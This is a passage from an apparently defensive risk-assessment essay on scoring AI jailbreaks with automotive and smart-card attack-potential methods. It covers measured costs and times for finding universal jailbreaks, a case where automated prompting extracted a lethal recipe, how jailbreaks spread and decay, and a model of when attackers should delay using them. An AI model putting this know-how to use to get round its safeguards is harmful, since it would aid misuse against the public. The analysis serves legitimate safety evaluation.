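The CVSS approach uses the same network vector, and a jailbreak requires no action from anyone but the attacker. The remaining inputs are privileges and complexity. An ordinary user account counts as low privilege, which has a weight of 0.62.

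| | Low complexity | High complexity |
|---|---|---|
| No account needed | 3.89, high | 2.22, medium |
| Ordinary account needed | 2.84, medium | 1.62, low |

The ratings run from high to low, but little of that spread reflects the safeguards. Requiring an account lowers the rating of an easy attack from high to medium, although anyone can open an account in minutes. Most chat models require one for serious use, so this input hardly varies between models. That leaves only complexity, which has just two levels, to distinguish them.

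CVSS analysts also assume that the attacker already knows about the flaw. If a jailbreak works reliably once someone has it, its complexity is low whether it took ten minutes or six months to find. Most working jailbreaks therefore score 2.84. A ready-made sticker on a stop sign happens to get the same score if the analyst calls its vector "adjacent", because the weights for vector and privileges are swapped.

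### The five factors for a service that never closes

The attack-potential approach counts the effort of finding an attack, so it is more likely to distinguish a weak model from a strong one. Some of its factors do not apply well to jailbreaks.

Elapsed time is still the most useful factor. It covers finding the jailbreak and using it, and the analyst can add delays from account bans. But an attacker can shorten the elapsed time by paying for automated attempts, which someone testing stickers on a car can't do. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) describes a model that refused to help testers at the UK government's AI Security Institute make a lethal mixture. The testers' software sent it thousands of automated prompts until it gave them a recipe.

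For a jailbreak, expertise covers both knowledge of cybersecurity and skill at prompting language models. Anthropic separates the two, and a person can have one without the other. An attack path that ends with a break-in may need both, so the analyst should score whichever is higher and note which one it was.

Knowledge of the item nearly always scores 0, even though developers publish few details of how their classifiers work. For hardware, Breier and Hou treat knowledge as public unless there is evidence that the attacker needs controlled information and can't recover it from a spare unit. An account with a chat model serves the same purpose as a spare unit, since the attacker can send prompts and see which ones get through.

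The window of opportunity means little for a chat service, which is open at all hours, so the score is 0. Breier and Hou cite research which found that this factor fails to separate remote from physical attacks even for cars. The only remaining limit is how long an account lasts before the developer closes it, and an analyst who has already added bans to the elapsed time shouldn't count them again here. A function that only vetted customers can use could reasonably score 4 or 10.

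The equipment is a computer and a browser, which scores 0, unless the attack needs special software. The tables have no entry for money, although queries may be an attacker's main expense.

The table scores a weak model and a hardened one. The levels are illustrative.

| Factor | Weak model | Hardened model |
|---|---|---|
| Elapsed time | Up to 1 day: 0 | Up to 6 months: 17 |
| Expertise | Proficient: 3 | Expert: 6 |
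| Knowledge of the item | Public: 0 | Public: 0 |
| Window of opportunity | Unlimited: 0 | Unlimited: 0 |
| Equipment | Standard: 0 | Standard: 0 |
| Sum and feasibility | 3, high | 23, low |
| Risk value if the impact is severe | 5 | 3 |
| Risk value if the impact is major | 4 | 2 |

This is the only one of the three approaches that gives a developer clear credit for making jailbreaks hard to find. However, the credit comes in one jump, when the time needed passes a month. With the last three factors at 0, the sum depends only on time and expertise. An attack that takes several experts a month scores 4 + 8 = 12, which is still high feasibility. If they need five weeks, the sum is 25 and feasibility is very low. On time and expertise alone, a jailbreak can rate medium only if a layman could find it but would need more than a month.

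The hardened model's rating is also fragile. If the attacker needs special software, the sum rises from 23 to 27, and the rating drops from low to very low. For a severe impact, the risk value falls from 3 to 2, below the level at which companies commonly act.

### What it costs to find a universal jailbreak

The difference between an hour and a month matters a lot to a developer, so it is worth measuring directly. The best public comparison is *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026), from the research nonprofit FAR.AI. In July 2026, FAR.AI tested the flagship models of four developers with 1,500 candidate jailbreaks. Software assembled 1,000 of them at random from known building blocks, mostly from public sources, and an experienced tester put together the other 500 by hand.

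The team had 72 harmful requests in each of five domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and cyber. Running every candidate jailbreak on every request would have been too expensive, so each one first had to succeed on at least half of a small sample of requests, then of a larger sample. A jailbreak that passed both tests counted as universal if it succeeded on at least 75% of the requests in at least one domain.

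| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random candidates | Among 500 expert candidates | Average cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | More than $14,200, if one exists |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | More than $14,200, if one exists |

The attack on Grok 4.5 surely rates high on the carmakers' scale. The tester's skill made attacks succeed much more often on the two weaker models, but random search found plenty of successful attacks without that skill.

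*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI's announcement, reports that $58 was enough for an attack on Grok 4.5 that worked in every domain. This is a stronger claim than the technical report makes, since that report requires success in only one domain and records no universal jailbreak for Grok 4.5 in biology. The announcement also gives a cost of $24 for Grok 4.5 in the cyber domain.

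The $24 is an average, meaning total spending divided by the number of jailbreaks found. A real attacker needs only one jailbreak and has to make sure it is reliable. Timm and colleagues therefore also estimated the cost for someone who tries candidates one at a time, starting with 8 requests. If a candidate succeeds on at least half of them, the attacker continues to 103 requests, and stops searching when a candidate succeeds on at least three quarters. The expected cost is

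cost = c × [8 + s × (103 − 8)] × (N / W) × R

where c is the average price of one attempt, s is the average chance that a candidate passes the 8-request screen, N is the number of candidates and W is the number expected to pass both tests. R corrects for near-duplicates. It is 1 if the successful candidates are all different and larger if many are variations on one idea, because ten copies of the same jailbreak are harder to stumble on than ten separate ones. The quick screen saves a lot of money. If one candidate in ten passes it, the attacker makes an average of 17.5 attempts per candidate instead of 103.

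In the cyber domain, this method puts the cost of a jailbreak at $206 for Grok 4.5 and $581 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. If the attacker skips the quick screen, the costs rise to $954 and about $6,200. The cost for Grok 4.5 is therefore $24, $206 or $954, depending on the calculation. The models ranked in the same order whichever settings the team chose, so the ranking is more reliable than any single dollar figure.

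The $14,200 floor comes from searches that found nothing. It is the same for Claude Fable 5, for GPT-5.6 Sol and for Grok 4.5 in biology, so it can't rank them. If none of N random candidates works, one can be 95% confident that the success rate is below about 3 in N, because a higher rate would have produced at least one success 95% of the time. Timm and colleagues therefore set W to 3 when they find nothing. A longer search without success would have raised the floor.

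The floor also applies only to this kind of search. The team left out attacks that adapt to the model's answers, which can be more powerful but often cost more. The estimate assumes the attacker already has FAR.AI's software, and it includes only the price of queries, so a developer can't raise it by banning accounts. The team also didn't check whether the answers were accurate or gave anyone real uplift. Its automated graders missed 23.6% of the successful jailbreaks in a sample that people had also labelled, and wrongly counted 2.3% of the failures as successes. The number of jailbreaks is therefore probably too low, if anything.

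Even if the $14,200 floor is right, some attackers could afford it. Clymer and colleagues' hypothetical novice has up to $30,000, and a criminal who expects to profit from a break-in could treat the cost as an investment.

The team also sent each request ten times in plain words, and some succeeded without a jailbreak. Of the 36 more technical cyber requests, Grok 4.5 complied at least once with 3 and GPT-5.6 Sol with 1, while Claude Fable 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro complied with none. A request that succeeds this way has an attack-potential sum of 0.

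The results for plain requests may also help explain why the models differ. Claude Fable 5's service blocked all of these requests before the model began to answer. In the cyber domain, GPT-5.6 Sol's service blocked more than 80%, while Grok 4.5's and Gemini 3.1 Pro's blocked none. In biology, all four services blocked at least 80%, and the team found no universal jailbreak for any model. This suggests that screening requests separately from the model helps a lot, but it can't be the whole explanation, because the team also found no universal jailbreak for GPT-5.6 Sol in the chemical domain, where its service blocked almost no requests this way.

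### Newer models and other measures

Developers have released newer models since July. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of tests by the security company Gray Swan, gives the chance that a single jailbreak attempt succeeds. In November 2026, the chance of getting help with chemical weapons was 1.4% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon. If every attempt were independent, an attacker would need about 71 attempts on average to succeed once against the first model and 18 against the second. In practice, attempts that share an idea tend to fail together. A single success is also much easier to achieve than a universal jailbreak, so these figures don't show whether universal jailbreaks have become harder or easier to find.

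*How to Red Team an AI Model for Cyber Misuse* (Oathout, Rodriguez and Masciangioli, 2026) reports results on 1,849 prompts. The leading open-weight model gave a prohibited answer 44% of the time. Every leading closed model did so less than 16% of the time, and the best two less than 1%. The attack vector rating would be "high" for all of these models.

Breier and Hou cite earlier work on machine-learning models in automated driving, which concluded that no single value can express an attacker's effort. The same seems true of chat models. A developer could make a jailbreak cost more, succeed less often per attempt or take more expert time without achieving the other two.

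### What it costs an expert in hours

Dollar figures for random search don't apply to a skilled team that adapts its attack. The UK's AI Security Institute employs such a team and measures how long the team takes to break a model. Its leader, Davies, defines a universal jailbreak in *State of Jailbreaks* as one that lets a user carry out a harmful process that takes many exchanges with the model. This definition is more practical than FAR.AI's percentage, but harder for an outsider to check.

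Davies compares two models released six months apart. The team took about ten minutes to jailbreak the older one, using a public attack they already knew, and more than seven hours to jailbreak the newer one. The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* reports a 40-fold difference in expert effort between two models, also released six months apart, and says the institute found vulnerabilities in every system it tested (covered in UKTN's *AI safeguards improving but still vulnerable*, December 2025). In May 2026, The Star reported that the team had needed about six hours to get hacking tips out of OpenAI's newest chatbot, which may be easier than finding a universal jailbreak.

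The time needed to jailbreak a model can vary as much between types of request as between models. Davies says that in one case the team needed about five hours for a narrow set of biological requests but about ten minutes for other harmful requests to the same model. Jailbreaking the latest models from different developers took between about 30 minutes and about five hours. Davies attributes most of the improvement to targeted investment, such as separate classifiers, and only a little to models becoming more capable.

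On the standard's example scale, none of these differences affects the score for elapsed time. Ten minutes and seven hours both count as up to one day and score 0, even though the longer time reflects a 40-fold improvement in the safeguards.

An analyst can use the other factors to capture some of the difference between the two attacks. The ten-minute attack was public, so a proficient person could have used it, which gives a sum of 3. The seven-hour attack took a specialist team that has spent two years developing its methods. If the analyst scores this as multiple experts (8) with bespoke software (7), the sum is 15 and feasibility is medium. These scores are debatable, but they are better than assuming that anyone could have done the same in an afternoon.

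These hours are also a poor guide to how long a criminal would need. The institute's team works closely with developers, so it may know more than an outsider or have accounts that nobody bans. An ordinary customer would probably take longer.

### The Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale

The measures so far describe how hard a jailbreak is to find. To decide how urgently to respond, the developer also has to know what the attacker gains from it. In July 2026, Anthropic published a draft scale for this purpose, which it was developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other companies. The Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale covers only jailbreaks that unlock help with cyberattacks. It has five levels, from CJS-0 (no severity) to CJS-4 (critical), and each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below.

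The assessor scores the jailbreak on four axes and adds the scores to get a level. The table lists the closest equivalent of each axis in the carmakers' method.

| Axis | What it measures | Nearest automotive counterpart |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far one successful jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools | Impact rating, combined with the dominance test |
| Breadth | How many different targets, tasks or types of attack the jailbreak works on | Number of damage scenarios that one attack path can cause |
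| Ease of weaponization | How little effort and prompting skill it takes to turn a known jailbreak into a working attack | Elapsed time and expertise for someone who repeats a known attack |
| Discoverability | How easily an attacker can get hold of the jailbreak | Elapsed time and expertise for the person who finds it, and knowledge of the item |

A jailbreak gets the maximum capability gain score of 4 if it either produces expert-level output or greatly speeds up experts' work, and misuse would have severe consequences. The score is lower if much of the output is wrong and the attacker needs expertise to pick out the useful parts. If capability gain is 0, the scoring stops and the jailbreak is CJS-0, however easy it is to use.

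This stopping rule does the same job as Breier and Hou's dominance test. TARA's impact rating has no such comparison with other tools.

Anthropic illustrates the rule with Log4Shell, a critical flaw in widely used logging software that became public in December 2021. In two of its examples, a jailbroken model finds the flaw in December 2021, when no other tool can, so the jailbreak is serious. In a third, a present-day model does essentially the same thing, but every scanner now detects the flaw, so capability gain is 0 and the jailbreak is CJS-0.

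Breadth resembles what Breier and Hou call leverage. An attack has "extended" leverage if its result carries over to other units, as a key shared across a fleet does, or if it defeats a check that other controls depend on. But breadth is about how many kinds of attack a jailbreak unlocks, rather than mostly about how many cars are at risk. A jailbreak that works on only one vulnerability scores 0 for breadth, even if thousands of companies have that vulnerability.

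The sum of the scores is a floor. An assessor can raise the final level but can't lower it. Anthropic gives three possible reasons to raise it:

- One output is dangerous enough by itself, such as a new critical flaw in widely used software, even if the jailbreak is narrow or unreliable.
- The developer has no fix in the near term.
- The jailbreak becomes much more dangerous in combination with another known weakness.

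The lack of a fix wouldn't change a carmaker's risk value, because TARA keeps treatment separate from the rating. Combining one weakness with another would make a longer attack path. The floor applies within a single assessment, so a later assessment can come out lower, as Log4Shell shows.

Carmakers add up the effort an attack needs, then look up effort and impact together in a matrix, where a negligible impact gives a risk value of 1 however easy the attack is. The CJS scale instead adds harm and ease in the same sum, so an extra point for discoverability counts as much as an extra point for capability gain. Apart from the stopping rule, a jailbreak that offers little but is easy to find can score the same as one that offers a lot but is hard to find.

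An analyst therefore can't convert a CJS level into a feasibility rating, or use it as the impact rating and then multiply by ease, which the level already includes. The separate axis scores are more useful than the level. Suppose the customer in the running example can choose between a weak model that is easy to jailbreak and a strong one that is hard to jailbreak. The weak model scores high on discoverability but perhaps 1 on capability gain, because other tools write code that is nearly as good. The strong model might score 4 on capability gain and 0 on discoverability. A single level wouldn't show that the two developers have opposite problems.

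### Objections to the scale

The scale's name and five bands resemble those of CVSS, and Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* argues that the scale may repeat CVSS's faults. CVSS scores measure how severe a flaw is in theory, but not whether anyone is exploiting it or whether the affected system is exposed. Security teams still used them for years to decide what to fix first. The US cybersecurity agency CISA no longer bases its repair deadlines for federal agencies on CVSS scores.

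Resilient Cyber's main complaint is that the four axes leave out where the model is running. The same jailbreak can do more harm in an agent that can change a company's live systems than in a customer service chatbot. TARA avoids this problem because the analyst defines the item and writes damage scenarios before rating anything. A company that deploys someone else's model would have to add that context itself, and the newsletter expects most won't, as happened with CVSS.

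The other objection is that developers score jailbreaks of their own models. Resilient Cyber compares this to software vendors running their own vulnerability scoring. Barton-Cooper, a researcher who has reported jailbreaks, writes in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* that companies judge these reports behind closed doors and have an incentive to play down their severity. The floor rule doesn't help much, because a developer that wants a low level can give low scores on the axes.

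Capability gain is the axis most exposed to this. In Anthropic's own tests, several weaker models could reproduce the demonstrations that had led to Fable 5's temporary suspension, which would mean a low score. That score may well be right, but Anthropic had a strong interest in the result. To confirm it, an outside assessor would need access to the jailbreak and the weaker models.

The newsletter Resilient Cyber would prefer a scale under an independent body and suggests the AI Vulnerability Scoring System from OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes security guidance. That system covers AI vulnerabilities in general, including poisoned training data and misaligned agents. Its founding members include the newsletter's author and people from Anthropic, Google and Microsoft, so moving the work there would reduce the developers' influence but not remove it.

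So far, the industry has done this work itself. In November 2026, the Frontier Model Forum proposed a CVSS-style system that rates jailbreaks by capability gain, scope and ease of deployment (Ferreira, 2026, *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*). These criteria are close to those in Anthropic's draft, but the Forum's members include the companies whose models it would grade, so the objection about independence still applies.

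### A high rating is weak evidence about safeguards

A high feasibility rating does not prove that a model's safeguards are weak, though it is often misread that way. Under the attack vector approach, a jailbreak rates high because the model is online. Under attack potential, any jailbreak that takes up to a month rates high unless it needs special equipment, secret knowledge or restricted access. If a developer increased the time an attack takes from an hour to three weeks, the rating would still be high, and a manager might conclude that the money spent on safeguards had been wasted.

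The error can also lead to bad comparisons. If one developer uses the vector approach and rates its model's jailbreaks high, while another uses attack potential, assumes six months of work and rates its own model's jailbreaks low, the difference reflects the tables they used. To compare the safeguards, a customer needs results from the same test on both models, with the same definition of a universal jailbreak, the same domain and roughly the same date. The sum of 3 or 23 is more informative than the label, and a measured cost or time is better than either.

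A low rating deserves at least as much suspicion, because it usually depends on elapsed time, which someone must have measured. The 17 points for the hardened model are an assumption. FAR.AI's search shows that many common attacks fail against Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, but it does not show that a determined expert would need more than a month. By December 2025, the AI Security Institute had found a way past the safeguards of every system it had tested, and the times its team has reported are in hours.

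Breier and Hou's rule of giving no credit without evidence therefore suggests a sum of about 15 rather than 23 for a well-defended chat model, based on a specialist team with its own software. That makes feasibility medium. For the customer who wants to break into one company's network, where the impact is major, the risk value rises from 2 to 3, which is enough for most companies to act. For a model like Grok 4.5, the sum is 3, feasibility is high and the risk value is 4.

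## Step five: rate finding an attack apart from repeating it

The sum of 15 for a well-defended chat model applies to a specialist team that finds its own jailbreak. If someone posts that jailbreak online, the next customer needs only an account, a few minutes and enough skill to use the attack code. That gives a sum of 3, so feasibility rises from medium to high even though the model hasn't changed.

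The team is the first attacker, who finds the attack, and the customer is a follower, who repeats it. ISO/SAE 21434 gives each attack path a single rating, which is the part of the carmakers' method that fits jailbreaks worst. The rating's score for elapsed time covers both finding a weakness and using it. Breier and Hou point out that analysts score an attack against what experts know at the time. The rating therefore changes abruptly when somebody publishes the attack, and until then the analyst has no record of how easy it would be to repeat.

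### How smart-card evaluators split the score

Laboratories that certify smart cards, such as bank cards, already score finding an attack separately from repeating it. They work under the Common Criteria, an international scheme for evaluating IT security. But the scheme's general method, from which the carmakers took their five factors, combines finding and repeating, as GlobalPlatform (2026), an industry body for secure chips, notes. The Joint Interpretation Library's *Application of Attack Potential to Smartcards and Similar Devices* (2024), guidance shared by European certification bodies, explains that people who rely on the certificates need to know how much effort it takes both to demonstrate an attack and to carry it out "once a script is published on the Internet".

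*Application of attack potential to smartcards and similar devices* (2025) sets out the procedure. This is the edition that ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, publishes for the EU's own certification scheme. The evaluator first scores the effort of creating the attack and showing that it works on the card, including any equipment the attacker has to build. If an experiment reveals only part of a secret key, the evaluator also has to work out how the attacker would get the rest. This phase ends with a script, a step-by-step description of the attack. The evaluator then scores the effort for a different attacker to use the script on another card. Evaluators often estimate this second score without carrying out the whole attack.

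| Factor and levels | Points for finding | Points for repeating |
|---|---|---|
| Elapsed time: under 1 hour / under 1 day / under 1 week / under 1 month / over 1 month / over 4 months | 0 / 1 / 2 / 3 / 5 / 6 | 0 / 3 / 4 / 6 / 8 / 10 |
| Expertise: layman / proficient / expert / multiple experts | 0 / 2 / 5 / 7 | 0 / 2 / 4 / 6 |
| Knowledge: public / restricted / sensitive / critical / critical+ | 0 / 2 / 4 / 6 / 9 | 0 / 2 / 3 / 5 / impractical |
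| Access: under 10 cards / under 30 / under 100 / over 100 | 0 / 1 / 2 / 3 | 0 / 2 / 4 / 6 |
| Equipment: none / standard / specialised / bespoke / multiple bespoke | 0 / 1 / 3 / 5 / 7 | 0 / 2 / 4 / 6 / 8 |
| Special test cards: public / restricted / sensitive / critical | 0 / 2 / 5 / 9 | not allowed |

The rating uses the number of cards the attacker needs instead of the window of opportunity. More than a month of work scores 5 points if only the first attacker has to do it, but 8 if everyone who repeats the attack must. If the first attacker extracts a master key that all the cards share, repeating the attack generally scores zero because the script already contains the key.

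The evaluator then adds the two scores. A card with a total of 0–15 gets no rating. A total of 16–20 means the card resists attackers with basic potential, 21–24 enhanced-basic, 25–30 moderate, and 31 or more high.

Adding the scores makes sense for a certificate that covers the complete attack, but it can hide how easy the attack is to repeat. Suppose several experts need more than a month (5 + 7), sensitive knowledge (4) and bespoke equipment (5) to extract a shared master key from a card. The total is 21 for finding the attack plus 0 for repeating it, so the card counts as resistant to enhanced-basic attackers, although anyone who gets the key can repeat the attack without that work. Someone who rates jailbreaks should score finding and repeating separately and not add the two scores.

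The split also has a precedent in software, which is closer to a chat model than a chip is. The FIDO Alliance's *FIDO L1+ Application of Attack Potential* (2021), written for login products that replace passwords, makes the same distinction and notes that creating an attack generally takes most of the attacker's resources and skill.

### One fault attack, four ratings

Breier and Hou show how much the distinction matters for vehicle hardware. They used the carmakers' scale to score four attacks on control units without specific countermeasures, first for someone who has to develop the attack and then for people repeating it with different access.

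| Attack on the control unit | First attacker, own unit | Follower, own unit | Follower in a workshop | Follower, stranger's car |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read the memory through an open debug port | 4, high | 3, high | 7, high | 13, high |
| Disturb the power supply to skip an access check | 14, medium | 8, high | 12, high | 18, medium |
| Work out a secret key from the chip's power use | 14, medium | 8, high | 12, high | 18, medium |
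| Use an electromagnetic pulse to skip a check on the unit's software | 27, very low | 11, high | 15, medium | 21, low |

The electromagnetic pulse gets all four possible ratings. The first attacker must find the right position and moment, which can take up to six months and scores 17. A follower who knows both needs up to a week, which scores 1. The expertise and equipment stay the same, so the sum falls from 27 to 11 for someone who owns the unit. The other two sums are higher only because of access, as with the speed limiter. If the impact is major, the risk value ranges from 1 to 4 for the same pulse against the same chip. The debug port's sum barely changes because the first attacker has almost nothing to find.

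Breier and Hou rate the follower unless evidence shows that an attacker has to repeat the search on every unit. They argue that a car can stay in service for well over a decade, which leaves plenty of time for the procedure to become known. Even if nobody has published an attack, they use the follower's scores until the carmaker has evidence of resistance.

This reasoning is harder to apply to a chat model. A developer may replace a model within months and can change its safeguards for all customers at once, so a particular jailbreak has less time to spread. If the analyst rated only followers, nearly every jailbreak would be rated high, and the developer would get no credit for making jailbreaks harder to find. It's better to keep both ratings. The first attacker's rating describes the current risk if no working jailbreak is in circulation, and the follower's rating describes the risk if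 one spreads.

| Attack | First attacker | Follower | Risk value before and after publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owner removes a speed limit with a pulse (major impact) | 27, very low | 11, high | 1, then 4 |
| Stranger hides a stop sign with a pattern (severe impact) | 14, medium | 4, high | 4, then 5 |
| Customer jailbreaks a well-defended chat model (major impact) | 15, medium | 3, high | 3, then 4 |

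Their other rule requires stronger evidence of resistance if an attack has extended leverage, for example because its result carries over to other units. Extended leverage raises the requirement from a recorded argument to a documented evaluation for a moderate impact, and from a documented evaluation to test results on a production-representative unit for a major or severe impact.

Jailbreaks usually have extended leverage, because a prompt that works from one account will probably work from another. By this rule, a developer that claims its model resists major-impact jailbreaks has to show tests of the version customers use. The sign pattern also has extended leverage, because it can fool every car with the same camera and software.

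### What each use costs

The sign and the jailbreak look much alike in the last table, which leaves out an important difference. Each use of the pattern takes another trip to another junction, and each use of the jailbreak takes a few seconds of copying. A simple formula makes this visible. If an attack costs F to find, N people use the result and each use costs r, the average cost per use is

F/N + r

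In the table, F is $14,000, roughly FAR.AI's lower bound for the two models that resisted its search. A month of an expert's time on a sign pattern might cost about the same. For the jailbreak, r is near zero. For the sign, suppose printing and travel cost $50 and the attacker has a 1% chance of a penalty worth $10,000, which adds $100 in expected cost.

| People who use the result | Cost per use, jailbreak | Cost per use, sign |
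|---|---|---|
| 1 | $14,000 | $14,150 |
| 10 | $1,400 | $1,550 |
| 1,000 | $14 | $164 |
| 100,000 | $0.14 | $150.14 |

The two attacks cost almost the same for one user, but for a thousand users the sign costs more than ten times as much per use as the jailbreak, and sharing the sign attack further barely lowers its cost. The sign's costs are invented, but any realistic value of r produces the same pattern.

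A developer can also use the formula to choose between safeguards. If a thousand people share a jailbreak, doubling the cost of finding it adds only $14 per use, while an identity check that costs each user $50 to get around adds $50. If one group keeps the jailbreak to itself, doubling the cost of finding it adds $14,000, and the identity check still adds $50. Bans and identity checks therefore do more against shared jailbreaks, while hardening the model does more against private ones. Blocking a jailbreak soon after it appears also raises the cost per use, because it keeps N small.

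F/N is an average and not necessarily what anyone pays. Someone who posts a jailbreak for fun pays all of F, and followers pay only r. A seller has to charge at least F/N per buyer to recover the cost. Sharing also matters less for weak models, because people can afford to find their own jailbreaks. By Timm and colleagues' calculation, a customer with their software could find a new one for Grok 4.5 for $58.

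### Cars that an attacker can reach from anywhere

Physical attacks on vehicles, like attacks on AI models, can be easy to copy. A file with a printable pattern is as easy to share as a prompt, although a pattern made for one car often fails on another. Protesters in San Francisco posted videos on social media of how they stopped robotaxis, and anyone who watched one could do the same with a traffic cone. In both cases, someone still has to go to the car or the junction to carry out the attack.

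Attacks through a car's internet connection remove even that limit. In July 2015, the security researchers Charlie Miller and Chris Valasek took control of a Jeep Cherokee from miles away while a journalist was driving it on a highway. They could disable its transmission. Fiat Chrysler recalled 1.4 million vehicles. When the researchers published their method, they left out the part that rewrote the software on one of the car's chips. That part had taken them months to work out, and anyone repeating the attack would have had to work it out again, so r stayed high even after publication.

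Repeating a more recent attack took no such expertise. In January 2025, the researchers Sam Curry and Shubham Shah described how they had got into a web portal for Subaru's employees. From there they could unlock and start customers' cars in the United States, Canada and Japan, and look up a year of each car's movements. They could find a particular car from its licence plate or a detail about its owner. Subaru fixed the vulnerability within a day of their report. The portal was a back-end system, which ISO/SAE 21434 excludes, so an analysis confined to the car would have missed it.

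For attacks like these, r is close to zero and one method can reach a whole fleet, much as a jailbreak can work for every customer of a chat model. An analyst should therefore ask whether someone must be physically present each time the attack is used. That predicts how hard an attack is to repeat better than whether the target is a car or an AI model.

### How jailbreaks spread

*Do Anything Now* (Shen, Chen and colleagues, 2023) is the most detailed study of how jailbreaks are shared, though it is now mainly of historical interest. The researchers collected 1,405 jailbreaks posted on Reddit, Discord and prompt-sharing websites between December 2022 and December 2023. Of the 803 accounts that posted them, 79% did so only once, while 28 kept refining and posting jailbreaks for more than 100 days. The most active account posted 36 over 250 days. Most posters were amateurs, so followers often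 discussed in the comments whether a prompt worked.

The team then grouped similar prompts into 131 families. About nine in ten families had fewer than nine members. On average, two accounts shared each of these smaller families on two sites over 42 days, while 24 accounts shared each larger family on seven sites over 208 days. The durations measure how long people kept posting a jailbreak, which may be longer or shorter than the time it worked. Still, the figures suggest that N varies greatly, with a few jailbreaks spreading widely and most disappearing soon after someone posts them.

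The popularity of individual jailbreaks also changes over time. *JailbreaksOverTime* (2025) simulates daily use from the votes that jailbreaks received on a sharing site. In the simulation, one prompt after another becomes dominant. Votes are only a rough guide to use, since attackers with serious plans may not vote.

More recently, Barton-Cooper wrote that many people who find jailbreaks publish them on X, partly because developers' reward programmes require secrecy agreements. Some may sell them instead. Barton-Cooper also cites reports that the terrorist group Boko Haram trains its members in jailbreaking. Training spreads the skill of making jailbreaks as well as finished prompts, and a developer can't remove that skill by blocking one prompt.

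This matters because an exact copy often fails. Timm and colleagues expected word-for-word public jailbreaks to work less well, since developers block the ones that circulate widely. The researchers mostly took ideas from public sources and rebuilt them. Someone who does this falls between a first attacker and a follower, because they start from other people's work but still have to search. That search takes little effort against a weak model and a lot against a well-defended one. An analyst who assumes that r is zero for every known idea will therefore overrate some attacks.

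### How far a jailbreak carries, and for how long

Many jailbreaks help only with a narrow set of requests. In FAR.AI's tests, most jailbreaks found by random search were universal in only one domain, such as cyber. Those assembled by an expert more often worked in three or more domains. A narrow jailbreak has fewer potential users, but it can still be harmful. Barton-Cooper notes that an alleged narrow jailbreak for cyberattacks led the US government to shut down access to Claude Fable 5 days after its launch.

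Attacks seem to have become harder to transfer to other companies' models. In 2023, Shen and colleagues found five prompts that succeeded more than 95% of the time on both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and the best prompts also worked on models from other developers. *PrompTrend* (Gasmi, Guesmi and colleagues, 2025) tested 198 attacks from online communities on nine commercial models and found limited transfer between models. The two studies used different prompts and measures, so the size of the change is uncertain.

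A jailbreak may also stop working when the developer updates the same model. Shen and colleagues tested the major families on three versions of GPT-3.5:

| Version (2023) | Average success of posted jailbreaks | Best jailbreak | Plain requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | 68.5% | 99.8% | 41.0% |
| June | 67.1% | 99.7% | 41.3% |
| November | 10.3% | 47.7% | 41.6% |

Almost nothing changed for three months, then most of the jailbreaks stopped working. Requests without a jailbreak succeeded as often as before, so the model wasn't just refusing more requests in general. The new version seems to have detected the jailbreaks themselves, because it refused even a simple sum when a jailbreak was attached. But slightly altered copies of the best jailbreak still succeeded up to 85.7% of the time.

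Tests from 2026 show a similar decline against much stronger safeguards. *For Research Purpose Only* (2026) reports attacks on several leading models in May 2026 and a later test on the newer GPT-5.6 Sol, after the developers had received the results. Four older attacks used for comparison failed on all 50 requests. The study's own attack still sometimes worked, but much less often than before. Because the later test used a different model, we can't tell how much of the decline came from reporting the attack and how much from a generally better model.

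A controlled experiment helps explain which kinds of update matter. In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) built 150 small language models and tested them all on the same jailbreaks. Some shared the same pretraining, the first stage in which a model learns from a large body of text, and differed only in the random order of examples in their later safety training. Others used the same data but had a new pretraining run with a different random start.

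Strong jailbreaks mostly keep working on new models, although their ranking changes, so an attacker may not have to start again with each one. The best of 91 jailbreak templates remained the best in 67% of model pairs after new safety training, but in only 27% after a new pretraining run. Even so, the 10% of prompts that worked most often on one model succeeded only about 7% less often on a model from another pretraining run.

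A follower with a single prompt could therefore find that it fails, while someone with a collection would probably still find one that works. These models had one billion parameters, far fewer than commercial ones, and no separate classifiers. They all learned refusal from the same kinds of public data. Commercial developers add new safeguards between versions, so jailbreaks probably carry over less well from one commercial version to the next.

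Timm and colleagues found uneven progress between two commercial versions of Grok. In an expert's set of jailbreaks, 10 were universal in biology on Grok 4.3 and none were on Grok 4.5. In the other four domains, the newer model had about as many universal jailbreaks as the older one, or more. How long a jailbreak lasts therefore depends on the domain as well as the model, so a developer that fixes one domain shouldn't lower N for the others.

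### The jailbreaks that nobody posts

All these measurements cover jailbreaks that someone made public or gave to researchers. An attacker with a strong jailbreak may prefer to wait, since using it risks revealing it and a later model could do more for them. The essay *Attackers are not burning their best jailbreaks (yet)* develops this argument and concludes that observed attacks may make current safeguards look stronger than they are. It adds that some capable groups may not bother with jailbreaks until models become useful enough to them.

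The essay's model has two quantities. The half-life h is the time after which a jailbreak has a 50% chance of still working. The doubling time τ is how long it takes for models' capabilities to double, for which the essay uses METR's figure of about 4.3 months for the length of task a model can complete. Each doubling adds one unit to the value of a working jailbreak, so it is worth 1 unit now, 2 after one doubling and 3 after two. The expected value of waiting Δ months is

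U(Δ) = (1 + Δ/τ) × 2^(−Δ/h)

The first factor grows as models improve, and the second shrinks as the jailbreak ages. Setting the derivative to zero gives the best delay:

Δ* = h / ln 2 − τ

If this is negative, the attacker should act at once. Waiting is better only if h is greater than τ × ln 2, which is about 3 months when τ is 4.3 months.

| Half-life of the jailbreak | Best delay | Expected value compared with using it now |
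|---|---|---|
| 1 month | None | The same |
| 3 months | About a day | Practically the same |
| 6 months | 4.4 months | 1.2 times |
| 12 months | 13 months | 1.9 times |
| 24 months | 30 months | 3.4 times |

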